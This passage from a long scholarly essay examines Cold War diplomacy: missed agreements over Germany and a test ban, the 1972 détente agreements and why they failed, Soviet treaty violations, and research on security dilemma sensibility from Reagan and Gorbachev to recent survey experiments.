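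The superpowers missed an agreement only if it was available and both governments preferred it to no agreement. The best evidence that it was available is a draft that negotiators had before them, or one that they later signed. To show that both governments preferred it, a historian needs private records from both capitals. The historian also has to ask whose preference counted, since a foreign minister may want a treaty that his party leader will reject.

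Finally, the historian has to show that a small change would have been enough to secure the agreement. That means naming the change, showing that leaders could realistically have made it, and following events forward to see who else might have stopped the agreement. A clearer message or a cancelled flight counts as a small change, but replacing Khrushchev with Molotov does not.

An agreement on a united, neutral Germany was arguably available in 1953–55, since Molotov had proposed terms in some detail. The evidence that both sides wanted it is much weaker. From 1952 the Western governments insisted that a united Germany must be free to join them, and they evidently preferred half of Germany as an ally to all of it as a neutral. Malenkov and Molotov may well have wanted to trade unification for neutrality in 1953, but Khrushchev did not.

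The records of a foreign ministers' conference in Geneva in late 1955 show that both mistrust and interest shaped the Soviet position on Germany. Dulles announced that the two sides had reached "a quite remarkable degree of parallel thinking" on European security, and Molotov flew home to ask for permission to discuss German elections. Khrushchev objected partly out of mistrust, saying that there were "many hidden dangers" and that Dulles was manoeuvring. But he also said that he wanted to keep the system in East Germany, and the other leaders supported him.

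Roberts argues that there was an opportunity, because an earlier Western response to the security proposals might have strengthened Molotov against Khrushchev. That is possible, but a lot else would have had to change. The West would have had to want a neutral Germany, Molotov to win a power struggle, and the Soviet leaders to stay calm after the revolt of 1953. Roberts also describes a more modest bargain, in which the two German states stayed in their alliances while all of Europe signed a security pact. This is a better candidate for a missed agreement, because governments from both blocs accepted something like it at Helsinki twenty years later.

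The two sides were much closer on a complete test ban in 1962–63. Khrushchev would accept three inspections a year and Kennedy wanted seven, so a treaty with five would have fallen between them. In April 1963, Khrushchev complained to Norman Cousins, a visiting American editor, that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three because he believed the Americans would settle for that. He felt cheated when the Americans then asked for more. A clearer message might have prevented the misunderstanding.

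The gap also came directly from mistrust. The Americans wanted inspectors because they expected cheating, and Soviet leaders resisted because they expected spying. But it is uncertain whether both governments preferred five inspections to no agreement. Kennedy needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and many senators thought that even seven inspections were too few. Khrushchev might not have gone back to ask his colleagues for more than three. The case comes closer to passing than Germany does, but the evidence is incomplete.

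Mistrust may not explain why the three governments did not sign a test ban treaty until 1963. Eisenhower had offered a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Kennedy had offered one in 1962. Khrushchev refused both times, then accepted much the same terms the following year. He may not have wanted a ban until his scientists had finished the large tests of 1961 and 1962. If so, his interests had changed, and he need not have trusted Kennedy any more than before.

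### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that real conflicts of interest are enough to explain these failures without psychology. The dispute over Germany supports this objection, since each side wanted the whole country on terms the other could not accept. Larson can reply that mistrust shaped the interests themselves. Western leaders refused a neutral Germany partly because they expected Moscow to dominate it, and Khrushchev thought that if the West got East Germany it would go on to demand Poland and Czechoslovakia. The reply is fair but risky for her theory, because if historians may count agreements that governments would have wanted without mistrust, almost every failed negotiation becomes a missed opportunity.

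Hindsight makes the problem worse. Historians who know how much harm the Cold War did will easily find missed chances for agreement. Columbia Magazine's *Book Review* of Robert Dallek's *The Lost Peace*, for example, summarises a series of regrets, such as "if only" Truman had pressed for another summit with Stalin after the atomic bombing of Japan. Traps that leaders avoided are harder to see, because nothing happened. Records written at the time, such as Malenkov's statement of 2 June, help somewhat because the people who wrote them did not know how events would turn out. But they cannot show whether a settlement would have lasted. Roberts admits that a neutral Germany might have grown discontented and made Europe less stable.

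Domestic politics is also a rival explanation. As Larson acknowledges, distrust of a foreign enemy can be useful at home, and in 1953 Khrushchev used it against his colleague Beria. The charge against Beria worked because his colleagues were ready to believe that concessions to the West were treason, so mistrust still matters in this explanation. But correcting a leader's judgement of his opponent would not have been enough. Churchill's summit proposal faced obstacles in several capitals, and a review by Stanke (2006) summarises Klaus Larres's study of it as concluding that the opportunity was "always slim at best".

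Melvyn Leffler's *For the Soul of Mankind* (2007) covers much of the same history as Larson's book. He studies five moments when leaders considered easing the conflict: the origins of the Cold War, the months after Stalin's death, the aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis, the decline of détente and the Gorbachev years. He argues that leaders on both sides understood the harm the rivalry caused and often wanted peace, but that ideology, domestic pressures and the international system limited what they could do. The Christian Science Monitor's *The unmaking of the cold war* praised him for documenting "lost opportunities".

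Reeves sees a contradiction in Leffler's *For the Soul of Mankind*, in a review of the same title. Leffler treats these moments as missed opportunities, yet shows leaders with so few options that they could hardly have acted differently. Reeves asks whether, in that case, there were any opportunities to miss.

Leffler's defenders could answer that even tightly constrained leaders had some choice, as Gorbachev later showed. They could also distinguish limits that leaders could not change, such as the existence of two armed blocs, from beliefs they could have questioned. But Reeves's point is also a problem for Larson's argument. The more deeply rooted a leader's mistrust was, the better it explains why he rejected an offer, but the less likely it is that a small change would have led him to accept.

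Larson's best answer is that leaders can sign an agreement while still mistrusting the other side. Eisenhower and Dulles remained suspicious of Moscow in 1955, but they signed the Austrian treaty because they could see for themselves whether Soviet troops left.

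## Why did the agreements of 1972 not produce lasting trust?

In 1972 the superpowers signed agreements far more ambitious than the Austrian treaty, though neither had changed its mind about the other's intentions. They looked forward to "the strengthening of trust between States" in the opening lines of the two agreements on nuclear missiles. Relations improved for about two years and then worsened, until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended what was left of détente.

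### What the two governments signed

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It let each country defend two areas against missiles, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors in each (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*). In 1974 the two governments cut this to one area each (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, so that they could not help defend the interior. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests".

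On the same day they signed the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, the core of SALT I. According to NTI's *SALT I*, it barred new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles for five years, though each side could finish the silos it had begun. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 missile launchers on submarines, and the United States 710. Soviet land-based missiles had risen from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the talks, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, so the freeze left Moscow ahead in launchers on land and at sea. The agreement did not limit bombers or missiles that carried several warheads, and the United States led in both.

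Three days later Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations, a declaration of twelve points about how the two countries would behave.

The Biological Weapons Convention had opened for signature that April. Governments that joined promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. The convention did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, so the United States had little left to give up by joining.

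### Two readings of the Basic Principles

In *Managing U.S.-Soviet Rivalry* (1983), the political scientist Alexander George treated the Basic Principles as an experiment in preventing crises. He attributed their failure partly to ambiguity about what the two sides had agreed to prevent and how they would do it.

The first point of the *Basic Principles of Relations*, as published by the American Presidency Project, commits both countries to "peaceful coexistence" and to relations based on equality and non-interference in each other's internal affairs. In Soviet doctrine, peaceful coexistence ruled out war between capitalist and communist states, but the contest between their systems went on, including Soviet help for "national liberation" movements. To an American reader, the phrase sounds like a promise to leave each other alone. Under the second point, "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage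 at the expense of the other" are inconsistent with good relations, which Washington could read as a ban on such help.

*Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) uses American archives and Soviet memoirs to show how differently the leaders valued the document. Brezhnev, who wanted the United States to recognise the Soviet Union as a political equal, told Nixon at the summit that it was "the most important document" they would sign. Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, had told Gromyko a month earlier that he accepted 95 per cent of the Soviet wording. But he recommended the text to Nixon partly because they could say it rejected the Brezhnev Doctrine, the Soviet claim to the right to use force to keep allied countries socialist. Kissinger was also courting China, largely by stressing the Soviet danger, so he had little reason to offer Moscow a real partnership.

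Historians disagree about who wrote which parts of the declaration. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* calls it a Soviet draft that the Americans accepted almost unchanged. Bowen credits the clause on unilateral advantage to Nixon and Kissinger, who meant it to restrain Moscow. Soviet writers approved of the clause too, because they took it to restrain the United States. In February 1973 Georgy Arbatov, who directed the Soviet institute for the study of the United States, praised it as a welcome contrast to the American "dogma" of military superiority, in an essay reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*.

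It is less clear how far Moscow thought it could still compete in the Third World. Bowen believes that Soviet leaders expected the superpowers to manage regional crises together. Stackhouse (2013) argues in *Détente or Razryadka?* that Americans expected détente to change Soviet conduct at home and in developing countries, while the Russian word *razryadka* covered only dealings between the two states, such as arms control and trade. Both may be right, since Moscow could want to help manage crises in the Middle East and still be free to act as it chose in Africa.

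### From the Middle East to Afghanistan

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which built on the Basic Principles, in Washington on 22 June 1973. The next night, at Nixon's house in California, Brezhnev warned him that the Middle East was close to war and pressed for a joint settlement. Nixon suspected that Brezhnev was trying to browbeat him into accepting Arab terms.

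Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Soviet leaders had learned of the plan a few days earlier and had flown Soviet families out, but they did not warn Washington. Both superpowers then flew weapons to their own side. On 24 October, as Israeli troops encircled an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire, Brezhnev proposed sending American and Soviet forces together and said he might otherwise have to act alone. American commanders put their forces on worldwide alert that night. Brezhnev sent no troops, and Kissinger went on to negotiate the separation of the armies largely without him.

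Each side could cite the Basic Principles against the other. Moscow had kept quiet about a war it knew was coming. Washington had answered a Soviet proposal for joint action with a nuclear alert, then used the peace talks to draw Egypt away from Moscow, gaining a considerable unilateral advantage.

Trade was the next disappointment. In a trade agreement of October 1972, the Nixon administration had promised the Soviet Union the same low tariffs that most American trading partners enjoyed. Senator Henry Jackson, who was concerned above all with Soviet Jews, and Representative Charles Vanik persuaded Congress to pass an amendment denying these tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration. President Gerald Ford signed it into law on 3 January 1975. The Soviet Union cancelled the agreement within two weeks, and the number of Jews allowed to leave fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to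 about 13,000 in 1975. In the Soviet view, the amendment broke two of the Basic Principles, the promise to promote trade and the rule against interference in internal affairs.

The SS-19 missile caused a different kind of quarrel. The Interim Agreement forbade converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The Americans' main worry was the SS-9, then the largest and most powerful Soviet missile, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). But the negotiators never agreed on what counted as heavy. On the day of signing, the American delegation announced that it would consider any missile heavy if it was significantly larger than the largest existing light one, and said it regretted that the Soviet side had refused a common definition. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its light SS-11s with the SS-19, which was much larger and could carry six warheads.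 A force of 350 SS-19s would carry 2,100 warheads, or about two for every American silo.

Many Americans felt cheated by the deployment. It went against the American statement but did not break the agreement, because Moscow had never accepted the statement. Soviet negotiators had issued their own declaration that month, claiming the right to build more submarines if America's allies did so, and the Americans had rejected it. If unilateral statements were binding on the other side, Washington would have been bound by the Soviet declaration too.

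Portugal left its colony of Angola in November 1975, and three armed movements fought over it. The United States secretly funded two of them, and South African troops invaded in their support. The Soviet Union armed the third, which won with the help of Cuban soldiers, who numbered about 36,000 by the following spring. Research in Cuban archives indicates that Fidel Castro sent the first troops without asking Moscow. American officials nevertheless saw the Cuban intervention as a Soviet operation by proxy and a clear breach of the promise of restraint.

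In July 1977 Somalia, then a Soviet ally, invaded Ethiopia to seize the Ogaden region. Moscow changed sides and flew weapons and thousands of Cuban troops to Ethiopia, which drove the Somalis out by March 1978. Soviet leaders could say they had defended a recognised border against an invader. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, later wrote that "SALT lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden". He thought the affair had ruined American support for arms control.

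The Politburo refused Afghan requests for Soviet troops in March 1979. It sent them in December, by which time its members feared that the country's new communist ruler, Hafizullah Amin, might turn to the United States. Carter saw the invasion as a possible advance towards the oil of the Persian Gulf. Like many of Stalin's moves, it is hard to classify as offensive or defensive, because it extended Soviet control by force but the men who ordered it seem to have been afraid of losing ground.

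### The hidden weapons programme and the radar

The disputes in Africa concerned vague promises, but in two other cases the Soviet Union broke a specific rule. The Soviet government eventually admitted one breach, and Russia's government admitted the other after the Soviet Union dissolved.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership expanded its germ weapons programme. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The Russian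 president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon when he renounced biological weapons, and assumed the Americans were hiding theirs better. This was the kind of false belief about a rival that Larson describes. It was also convenient for people whose careers depended on the programme.

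In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory, although the ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. Moscow claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and complained that American plans for radars in Greenland and Britain broke the same rule. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation. His government dismantled it before it came into operation.

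According to later Soviet accounts, the planners wanted to close a gap in their warning network and chose Krasnoyarsk because building farther north, on frozen ground, would have cost much more. If so, the radar was not part of the secret national missile defence that some American officials had feared. But the planners knowingly broke the rule to save money, which is poor evidence of good faith even if they had no aggressive purpose.

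### Would an expansionist state have signed?

The agreements of 1972 were weak evidence about Soviet motives, if Kydd is right that a signal reveals a state's motives only when an expansionist state would be unwilling to send it. The ABM Treaty spared Moscow a missile defence race against a richer and technically stronger rival. The Interim Agreement let it finish the launchers it was building and replace old missiles with new ones. Moscow risked nothing by signing the Basic Principles. A Soviet government that hoped to dominate Europe could have accepted these terms, and so could one that only wanted to be safe.

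The Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest evidence that signing an agreement did not show an intention to keep it, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and violated it. Moscow expected to escape detection, so it saw no risk in signing.

The same reasoning applies to the United States, which kept its bombers and its lead in multiple warheads and had already given up biological weapons. Soviet leaders therefore had no more reason than American leaders to change their opinion of the other side.

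Bowen argues that Brezhnev sincerely meant the Basic Principles to reassure, accepting some limits on his freedom of action, and that Nixon and Kissinger hardly tried to find out whether he was sincere. He considers three explanations of when American leaders judged Soviet signals correctly: whether the Soviet leader had risked his position at home, whether the signal matched what the Americans already thought of the Soviet Union, and whether the leaders had met in person. None of them explains this case. His own evidence suggests one reason for the Americans' indifference. Brezhnev used American acceptance of the principles to reconcile hardliners to concessions on missiles. Because the document strengthened him at home, Nixon could learn little from it about his sincerity.

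A state can also show its motives by keeping an agreement that it could safely break. But American satellites could see missile silos, so Soviet compliance with the missile limits revealed little about Soviet motives. Restraint in biological research would have been much stronger evidence, but nobody outside the Soviet Union could observe it.

### Did each side misread the other?

Misunderstanding certainly contributed to the failure. Eric Grynaviski, a political scientist whom Bowen cites, observes that the Basic Principles "meant different things to each superpower". When Soviet weapons reached Angola, American officials saw a broken promise, while Soviet officials saw ordinary competition. The reactions were reversed over the amendment on emigration, which Soviet officials saw as a broken promise.

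But the two governments probably could not have agreed on a clearer text. It would have had to say whether Moscow could arm a movement in Angola and whether Washington could push the Soviet Union out of Egyptian diplomacy, and neither government would have given up those options in 1972. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that "to foreclose Soviet opportunities is thus the essence of the West's responsibility", which leaves little room for the joint management that Brezhnev had in mind. There was no available agreement on the Third World that both governments would have preferred, so this was not a missed opportunity in Larson's sense.

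The vague wording itself did some harm, because it led to accusations of bad faith when the two governments' interests conflicted. George (1986), in *US-Soviet Global Rivalry*, concluded that general codes of conduct were unworkable and that the superpowers should deal with their rivalry case by case. Trying to negotiate an agreement about Angola alone would at least have shown both governments in advance whether they disagreed.

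### How far did Nixon and Brezhnev's rapport reach?

Nixon and Brezhnev held three summits in three years and seem to have enjoyed each other's company. Brezhnev stayed at Nixon's house, and at Camp David he drove Nixon alarmingly fast in the car Nixon had just given him. In a 1977 television interview quoted by Stackhouse, Nixon said that great powers had to set up a relationship "on a personal basis or in some fashion" so they could talk about their differences.

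Brezhnev had probably invested more in détente than Nixon had. The historian Vladislav Zubok, quoted by Bowen, describes Brezhnev's "personal and increasingly emotional involvement" in it. Nixon appears cooler in American records. Before the summit he approved a separate agreement on preventing accidental war after remarking, in effect, that it did not matter what they signed as long as they signed something. He wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, and Kissinger designed much of détente as a system of rewards and penalties. Both suggest that Nixon still worried about being exploited.

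The closest working relationship was between Kissinger and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger recalls almost daily exchanges in their private channel and credits the channel with an agreed approach to SALT, an agreement on access to Berlin and the 1972 summit. Stackhouse, who studied transcripts of their telephone calls, argues that the two men developed empathy and trust.

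They also kept their dealings from most of their own colleagues. William Rogers, the secretary of state, did not know about the negotiations over the Basic Principles until the summit. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary who had helped to shape the missile talks, later published an article in *Reader's Digest* called "Arms Control: The Russians Are Cheating!". If members of the cabinet had no part in the relationship, senators and generals are unlikely to have gained any trust from it.

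Nixon resigned over Watergate in August 1974, and Brezhnev's health began to fail soon afterwards. Nixon's departure does not fully explain the loss of trust, because his personal relationship with Brezhnev had already worked badly during the 1973 war, while Nixon was still president. Nixon's advisers answered a personal message from Brezhnev by ordering the alert, at a meeting that Nixon did not attend.

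### American politics

Another explanation is that opposition in Washington undermined détente, whatever Moscow did. Jackson distrusted the Interim Agreement because it allowed the Soviet Union more launchers. In September 1972 he got Congress to ask that any later treaty not hold the United States to lower numbers than the Soviet Union. Ford and Brezhnev accepted equal limits at Vladivostok in November 1974 of 2,400 missiles and bombers each, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Jackson then objected that the limits were too high.

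Watergate weakened Nixon, who had made the agreements, and Congress became more willing to challenge his successors. Reagan attacked détente when he ran against Ford for the Republican nomination in 1976, and Ford stopped using the word. Carter was already struggling to win the two-thirds Senate vote needed for the SALT II treaty before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

Soviet leaders had reason to wonder whether any president could keep a bargain. Wheeler and colleagues call confidence that a leader can do so "trust as capacity". Brezhnev could have thought Nixon sincere about tariffs and still have lost confidence in American promises.

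Nixon and Kissinger had made détente harder to defend by speaking of a "durable peace" in public while treating détente in private as a strategy for containing Soviet power. Voters who had expected peace then saw Cuban soldiers in Africa. Domestic politics explains the trade dispute well, since Congress acted over the president's objections. It explains less about Angola and Afghanistan, where Soviet decisions gave critics of détente their evidence.

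### What lasted

Some of what the two governments set up in 1972 kept working throughout. The ABM Treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission, in which officials from both sides met privately to discuss suspicious activity. It could not impose penalties. According to the official commentary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, every Soviet activity that the United States questioned there either stopped or proved acceptable once more information was available. The commentary does not mention Krasnoyarsk, so its account is too generous for the whole period, but it is fair for the 1970s.

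Soon after 1972, American satellites photographed new Soviet silos, which the Interim Agreement appeared to forbid. Soviet delegates explained that they were underground launch-control posts. The Americans eventually accepted this, but critics did not, and the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* still listed the silos among alleged violations. The Soviets also complained that shelters over American silos blocked their satellites' view, and the Americans changed the shelters.

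When the Carter administration reported to the Senate on this record, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance admitted that Moscow had used every loophole but said he had found no clear-cut violation of SALT I, according to *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press article of the time. The Senate Intelligence Committee expected the Soviet Union to exploit any ambiguity in SALT II, and called the commission a valuable forum for resolving disputes. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* finds that the commission mattered much less under Reagan between 1981 and 1985, while accusations of cheating filled the press.

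The limits also lasted longer than the improved relations. When the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, each government said it would keep observing it. The ABM Treaty outlasted the Soviet Union by a decade. The United States withdrew in June 2002 after giving the six months' notice the treaty required, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

American supporters of these arrangements did not describe them as trust. The first principle of verification in *SALT II*, a paper defending the 1979 treaty, is that "we do not trust the Soviets". In a statement on SALT II, Soviet officials repeated their usual claim that such treaties rested on mutual trust. The statement is quoted in a hostile American study, *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*.

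The American description fits the record better. Each government counted on the other because it could watch the other's silos and respond in time. The agreements of 1972 come close to a natural experiment, since the same Soviet leaders signed them within weeks of each other. They broadly kept the missile limits, which satellites could check, and satellites detected the Krasnoyarsk radar years before it could have operated. But the Soviet leaders broke the biological convention on an enormous scale. Everard quotes the American analyst Amrom Katz, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden", and Biopreparat stayed hidden until Pasechnik defected.

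## Can leaders see that their own actions look threatening?

By the end of the 1970s, officials in Washington and Moscow each saw the other side's moves as aggression and their own as a reply. In *The Security Dilemma* (2008), Booth and Wheeler call the ability to escape this habit "security dilemma sensibility". A leader who has it is willing and able to see that a rival's military plans may have more than one motive, and takes this into account. Such a leader can "understand the role that fear might play" in the rival's behaviour, including fear that the leader's own actions have caused.

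### Seeing the fear and seeing its cause

Leaders can notice a rival's fear without seeing that their own actions caused it. Suppose state A holds a large military exercise near state B's border every autumn, and B responds by putting its bombers on alert. A's president may realise that B is afraid but blame B's history of invasions or its suspicious ideology, and hold the same exercise the next year. Only a president who sees that the exercise is frightening B has a reason to change it.

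Herz recommended in 1959 that leaders put themselves in an enemy's place, and Jervis later blamed security dilemmas on failures of empathy. According to Baker (2019), in *The Empathic Foundations of Security Dilemma De‐escalation*, Booth and Wheeler's main addition was that understanding an enemy should also teach leaders something about themselves. Baker complains that they say little about how leaders turn this understanding into action. He argues that a leader who cannot convey empathy to the other side has failed at empathy itself.

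Wheeler and the political scientist Marcus Holmes now treat security dilemma sensibility as a matter of degree. In his reply to Jervis and colleagues, Wheeler also distinguishes having it from believing that the rival has it. A president may understand a rival state's fear and still do nothing, because he assumes its leader would misread any gesture.

Security dilemma sensibility differs from sympathy. The Quincy Institute's *The Geopolitics of Empathy* points out that seeing a problem from another country's perspective does not require agreeing with that perspective. A president can recognize a rival's fears while thinking them absurd and its government loathsome.

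This sensibility also differs from trust. A frightened rival might strike first, so a president who recognises B's fear may be more careful around B without trusting it. Wheeler regards the sensibility as a precondition for trust between leaders, who must then find out whether the rival's fear is real.

### Why it is rare

One obstacle, described by the spiral model, is leaders' assumption that a rival can see their good intentions. In his 1976 book, Jervis quotes Dulles saying that Khrushchev "does not need to be convinced of our good intentions". On that assumption, Khrushchev's complaints about American bases had to be propaganda and his missiles had to be for attack.

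This assumption distorts how a government reads evidence. Suppose A's ministers think there is a 40 per cent chance that B is a security seeker, and B puts its bombers on alert during A's exercise. If B would do this eight times out of ten whether it was a security seeker or an aggressor, the alert should not change their estimate. But ministers who think the exercise is obviously harmless may suppose that a security seeker would react only one time in ten, and so lower their estimate to about 8 per cent. A minister with security dilemma sensibility avoids this error without having to think better of B.

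Abbe (2026), writing for the US Army War College, takes an example from Jervis. During a 1967 truce in the Vietnam War, American officials treated North Vietnamese forces in the south as evidence of aggressive intentions. The United States was sending more of its own troops and supplies at the time, but the officials did not consider that Hanoi could draw the same conclusion about the United States.

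The habit may also be partly instinctive. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Joshua Kertzer conclude that quick, intuitive judgement favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought tends to favour diplomacy. Their evidence comes from a time-pressure experiment, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of Cold War texts by American foreign policy officials, and a case study of Reagan.

Power seems to make leaders feel more threatened. *The Damocles Delusion* finds that in American diplomatic records from the Cold War, a sense of American power was associated with a greater perceived threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. Officials may have discussed their power more when they felt threatened, but in an experiment from the same work, rising power increased Americans' perception of threat. If so, the governments most able to frighten others may also be the quickest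 to feel threatened.

### Reagan and the war scare of 1983

Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB until 1982 and then led the Soviet Union until his death in February 1984, feared a surprise American attack. From 1981, in an operation known as RYAN, KGB officers abroad had to watch for signs of one, for example by counting lit windows in defence ministries. In 1983 Reagan announced his missile defence plan, and NATO prepared to install Pershing II missiles in West Germany, from where they could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people.

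NATO's rehearsal for nuclear war, Able Archer 83, ran from 7 to 11 November. According to American intelligence, the Soviet command put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, reported that Moscow had also warned its officers abroad of an alert at American bases, though there had been no such alert.

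Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November that the Soviet leaders were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them, without being soft on them, that nobody in Washington intended to attack them. In his memoirs he recalled his surprise at learning that many senior Soviet officials really were afraid of the United States. Like Dulles, he had wrongly assumed that American conduct made the country's good intentions clear to anyone.

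In a televised speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan said that dislike of each other's systems was "no reason to refuse to talk". He imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and finding that they had much in common. But he also said that talks could now succeed partly because the United States had restored its strength. Although he had recognised Moscow's fear, he showed much less awareness of his own part in it, and did not suggest that American rearmament had contributed to it.

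He had come closer to that awareness ten months earlier, when he announced his missile defence plan and acknowledged that defences combined with offensive weapons could be "viewed as fostering an aggressive policy". He went ahead anyway, and later offered to share the technology, apparently expecting that to resolve the concern. In August 1984 he joked into a microphone before a radio broadcast that he had outlawed Russia and that "we begin bombing in five minutes".

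**How serious was the scare?** In May 1984 an American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. A secret 1990 review for President Bush, released in 2015, criticised that estimate and concluded that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" without meaning to. The reviewers noted that American officers in Europe had seen signs of the Soviet alert and had not responded in kind. They thought this was the right choice, but that the officers had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

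The historian Simon Miles has since argued that there was no real scare, because Soviet commanders were watching Able Archer closely and knew it was an exercise. Marshal Akhromeyev, then a senior officer on the General Staff, later told the journalist Don Oberdorfer that he did not remember Able Archer, though he recalled being worried about NATO's larger autumn manoeuvres. Gordievsky said that KGB officers in London reported alarming signs they did not believe, because Moscow wanted such reports. The evidence of general Soviet fear is therefore stronger than the evidence that anyone in Moscow came close to ordering an attack.

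Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the fear of accidental war, heightened by the Able Archer exercise of November 1983, led Reagan to seek better relations with Moscow more than a year before Gorbachev took office. Jack Matlock, the White House adviser who helped draft Reagan's January 1984 speech on US–Soviet relations, disputed this. Reagan had approved a strategy in January 1983 that included negotiation, and he met Ambassador Dobrynin privately that February. His diary entry of 18 November 1983 does not mention the exercise, and the British passed on their full assessment of Soviet fears only in spring 1984, after the speech.

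Reagan was also running for re-election, and voters worried about war. The 1983 war scare may have strengthened an intention he already had. His tone changed more than his policy, since the missile defence programme continued and the Pershing missiles stayed.

### Gorbachev and common security

Soviet doctrine made it especially hard for the country's leaders to see that their own actions could look threatening. It treated capitalist states as hostile and held that a socialist state was peaceful by nature, so Soviet weapons could not reasonably frighten anyone. Gorbachev abandoned this claim in his "new thinking" on foreign policy.

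Its central idea was common security, the principle that in the nuclear age a country cannot make itself safe by making its rival less safe. A frightened rival will arm in reply, so each side has a selfish reason to care whether the other feels safe. An international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme popularised the term in a 1982 report. Its members included Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet expert on the United States who later advised Gorbachev.

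Wheeler and colleagues emphasise the influence of Gorbachev's closer advisers, including Chernyaev, Shevardnadze and Alexander Yakovlev. In February 1986, Gorbachev told the Communist Party's congress that security was increasingly a political problem that only political means could solve. Wheeler and colleagues argue that he understood that NATO governments could not tell whether the Soviet army's purpose was defensive while it was arranged to attack them, and that he accepted their fears as legitimate.

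The best private evidence cited for Gorbachev's empathy comes from his preparations for the Reykjavik summit. He told his colleagues that "nothing will come out of it" if Soviet proposals weakened American security. This shows that he took American security into account, but he gave the practical reason that the Americans would never agree. A skilled negotiator with no empathy for Reagan might have said the same.

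Gorbachev's treatment of Soviet forces is more convincing evidence. In the late 1970s, Moscow began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO deployed its Pershing missiles largely in response. In the INF Treaty, Gorbachev agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles, including all the SS-20s, while the United States destroyed 846. In his memoirs he called the SS-20 deployment an unforgivable adventure by his predecessors. He was judging their decisions in hindsight, but in May 1987, while he was still negotiating the treaty, the Soviet Union and its allies declared that their military doctrine was purely defensive and offered talks on reducing whichever side's forces were larger.

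Gorbachev thus saw that Soviet conduct had helped to cause Western fear, and he was willing to change that conduct. Whether he would have changed it if the Soviet economy had been healthier is a separate question, as is how much his larger concessions from 1988 on mattered.

### Experiments in China and the United States

If leaders can learn to see a rival's fear, perhaps citizens can too. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024) tested this in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, an experiment in surveys of the Chinese and American publics. Surveying both countries let them compare how each public saw the other. They had some participants consider the other country's point of view, to see whether this changed the policies people wanted.

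They found signs of security dilemma thinking in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective significantly changed people's policy preferences, but often towards escalation rather than cooperation. According to the summary on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, which lists Quek's work, perspective-taking can backfire when people see a threat to their identity and goals.

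In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) found that the effect also depended on what people already thought of the rival. The same action by the other country could lead one participant towards escalation and another away from it. This would make sense if perspective-taking makes people's existing beliefs more vivid. For example, an American who thinks Beijing feels surrounded may become more patient after imagining how it views American warships, while one who thinks Beijing wants to dominate Asia may imagine a plan for doing so and want more warships.

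*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), by contrast, reuses data from surveys and experiments in the two countries and finds that taking the other side's perspective reduced support for escalation. It has not been peer reviewed, so it should count for less.

*How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) reports parallel experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and mid-2023. Some people were prompted to think about how the security dilemma works in both directions, and others about trade, nuclear weapons, or the difference between offensive and defensive arms. None of these prompts easily reduced people's sense of threat.

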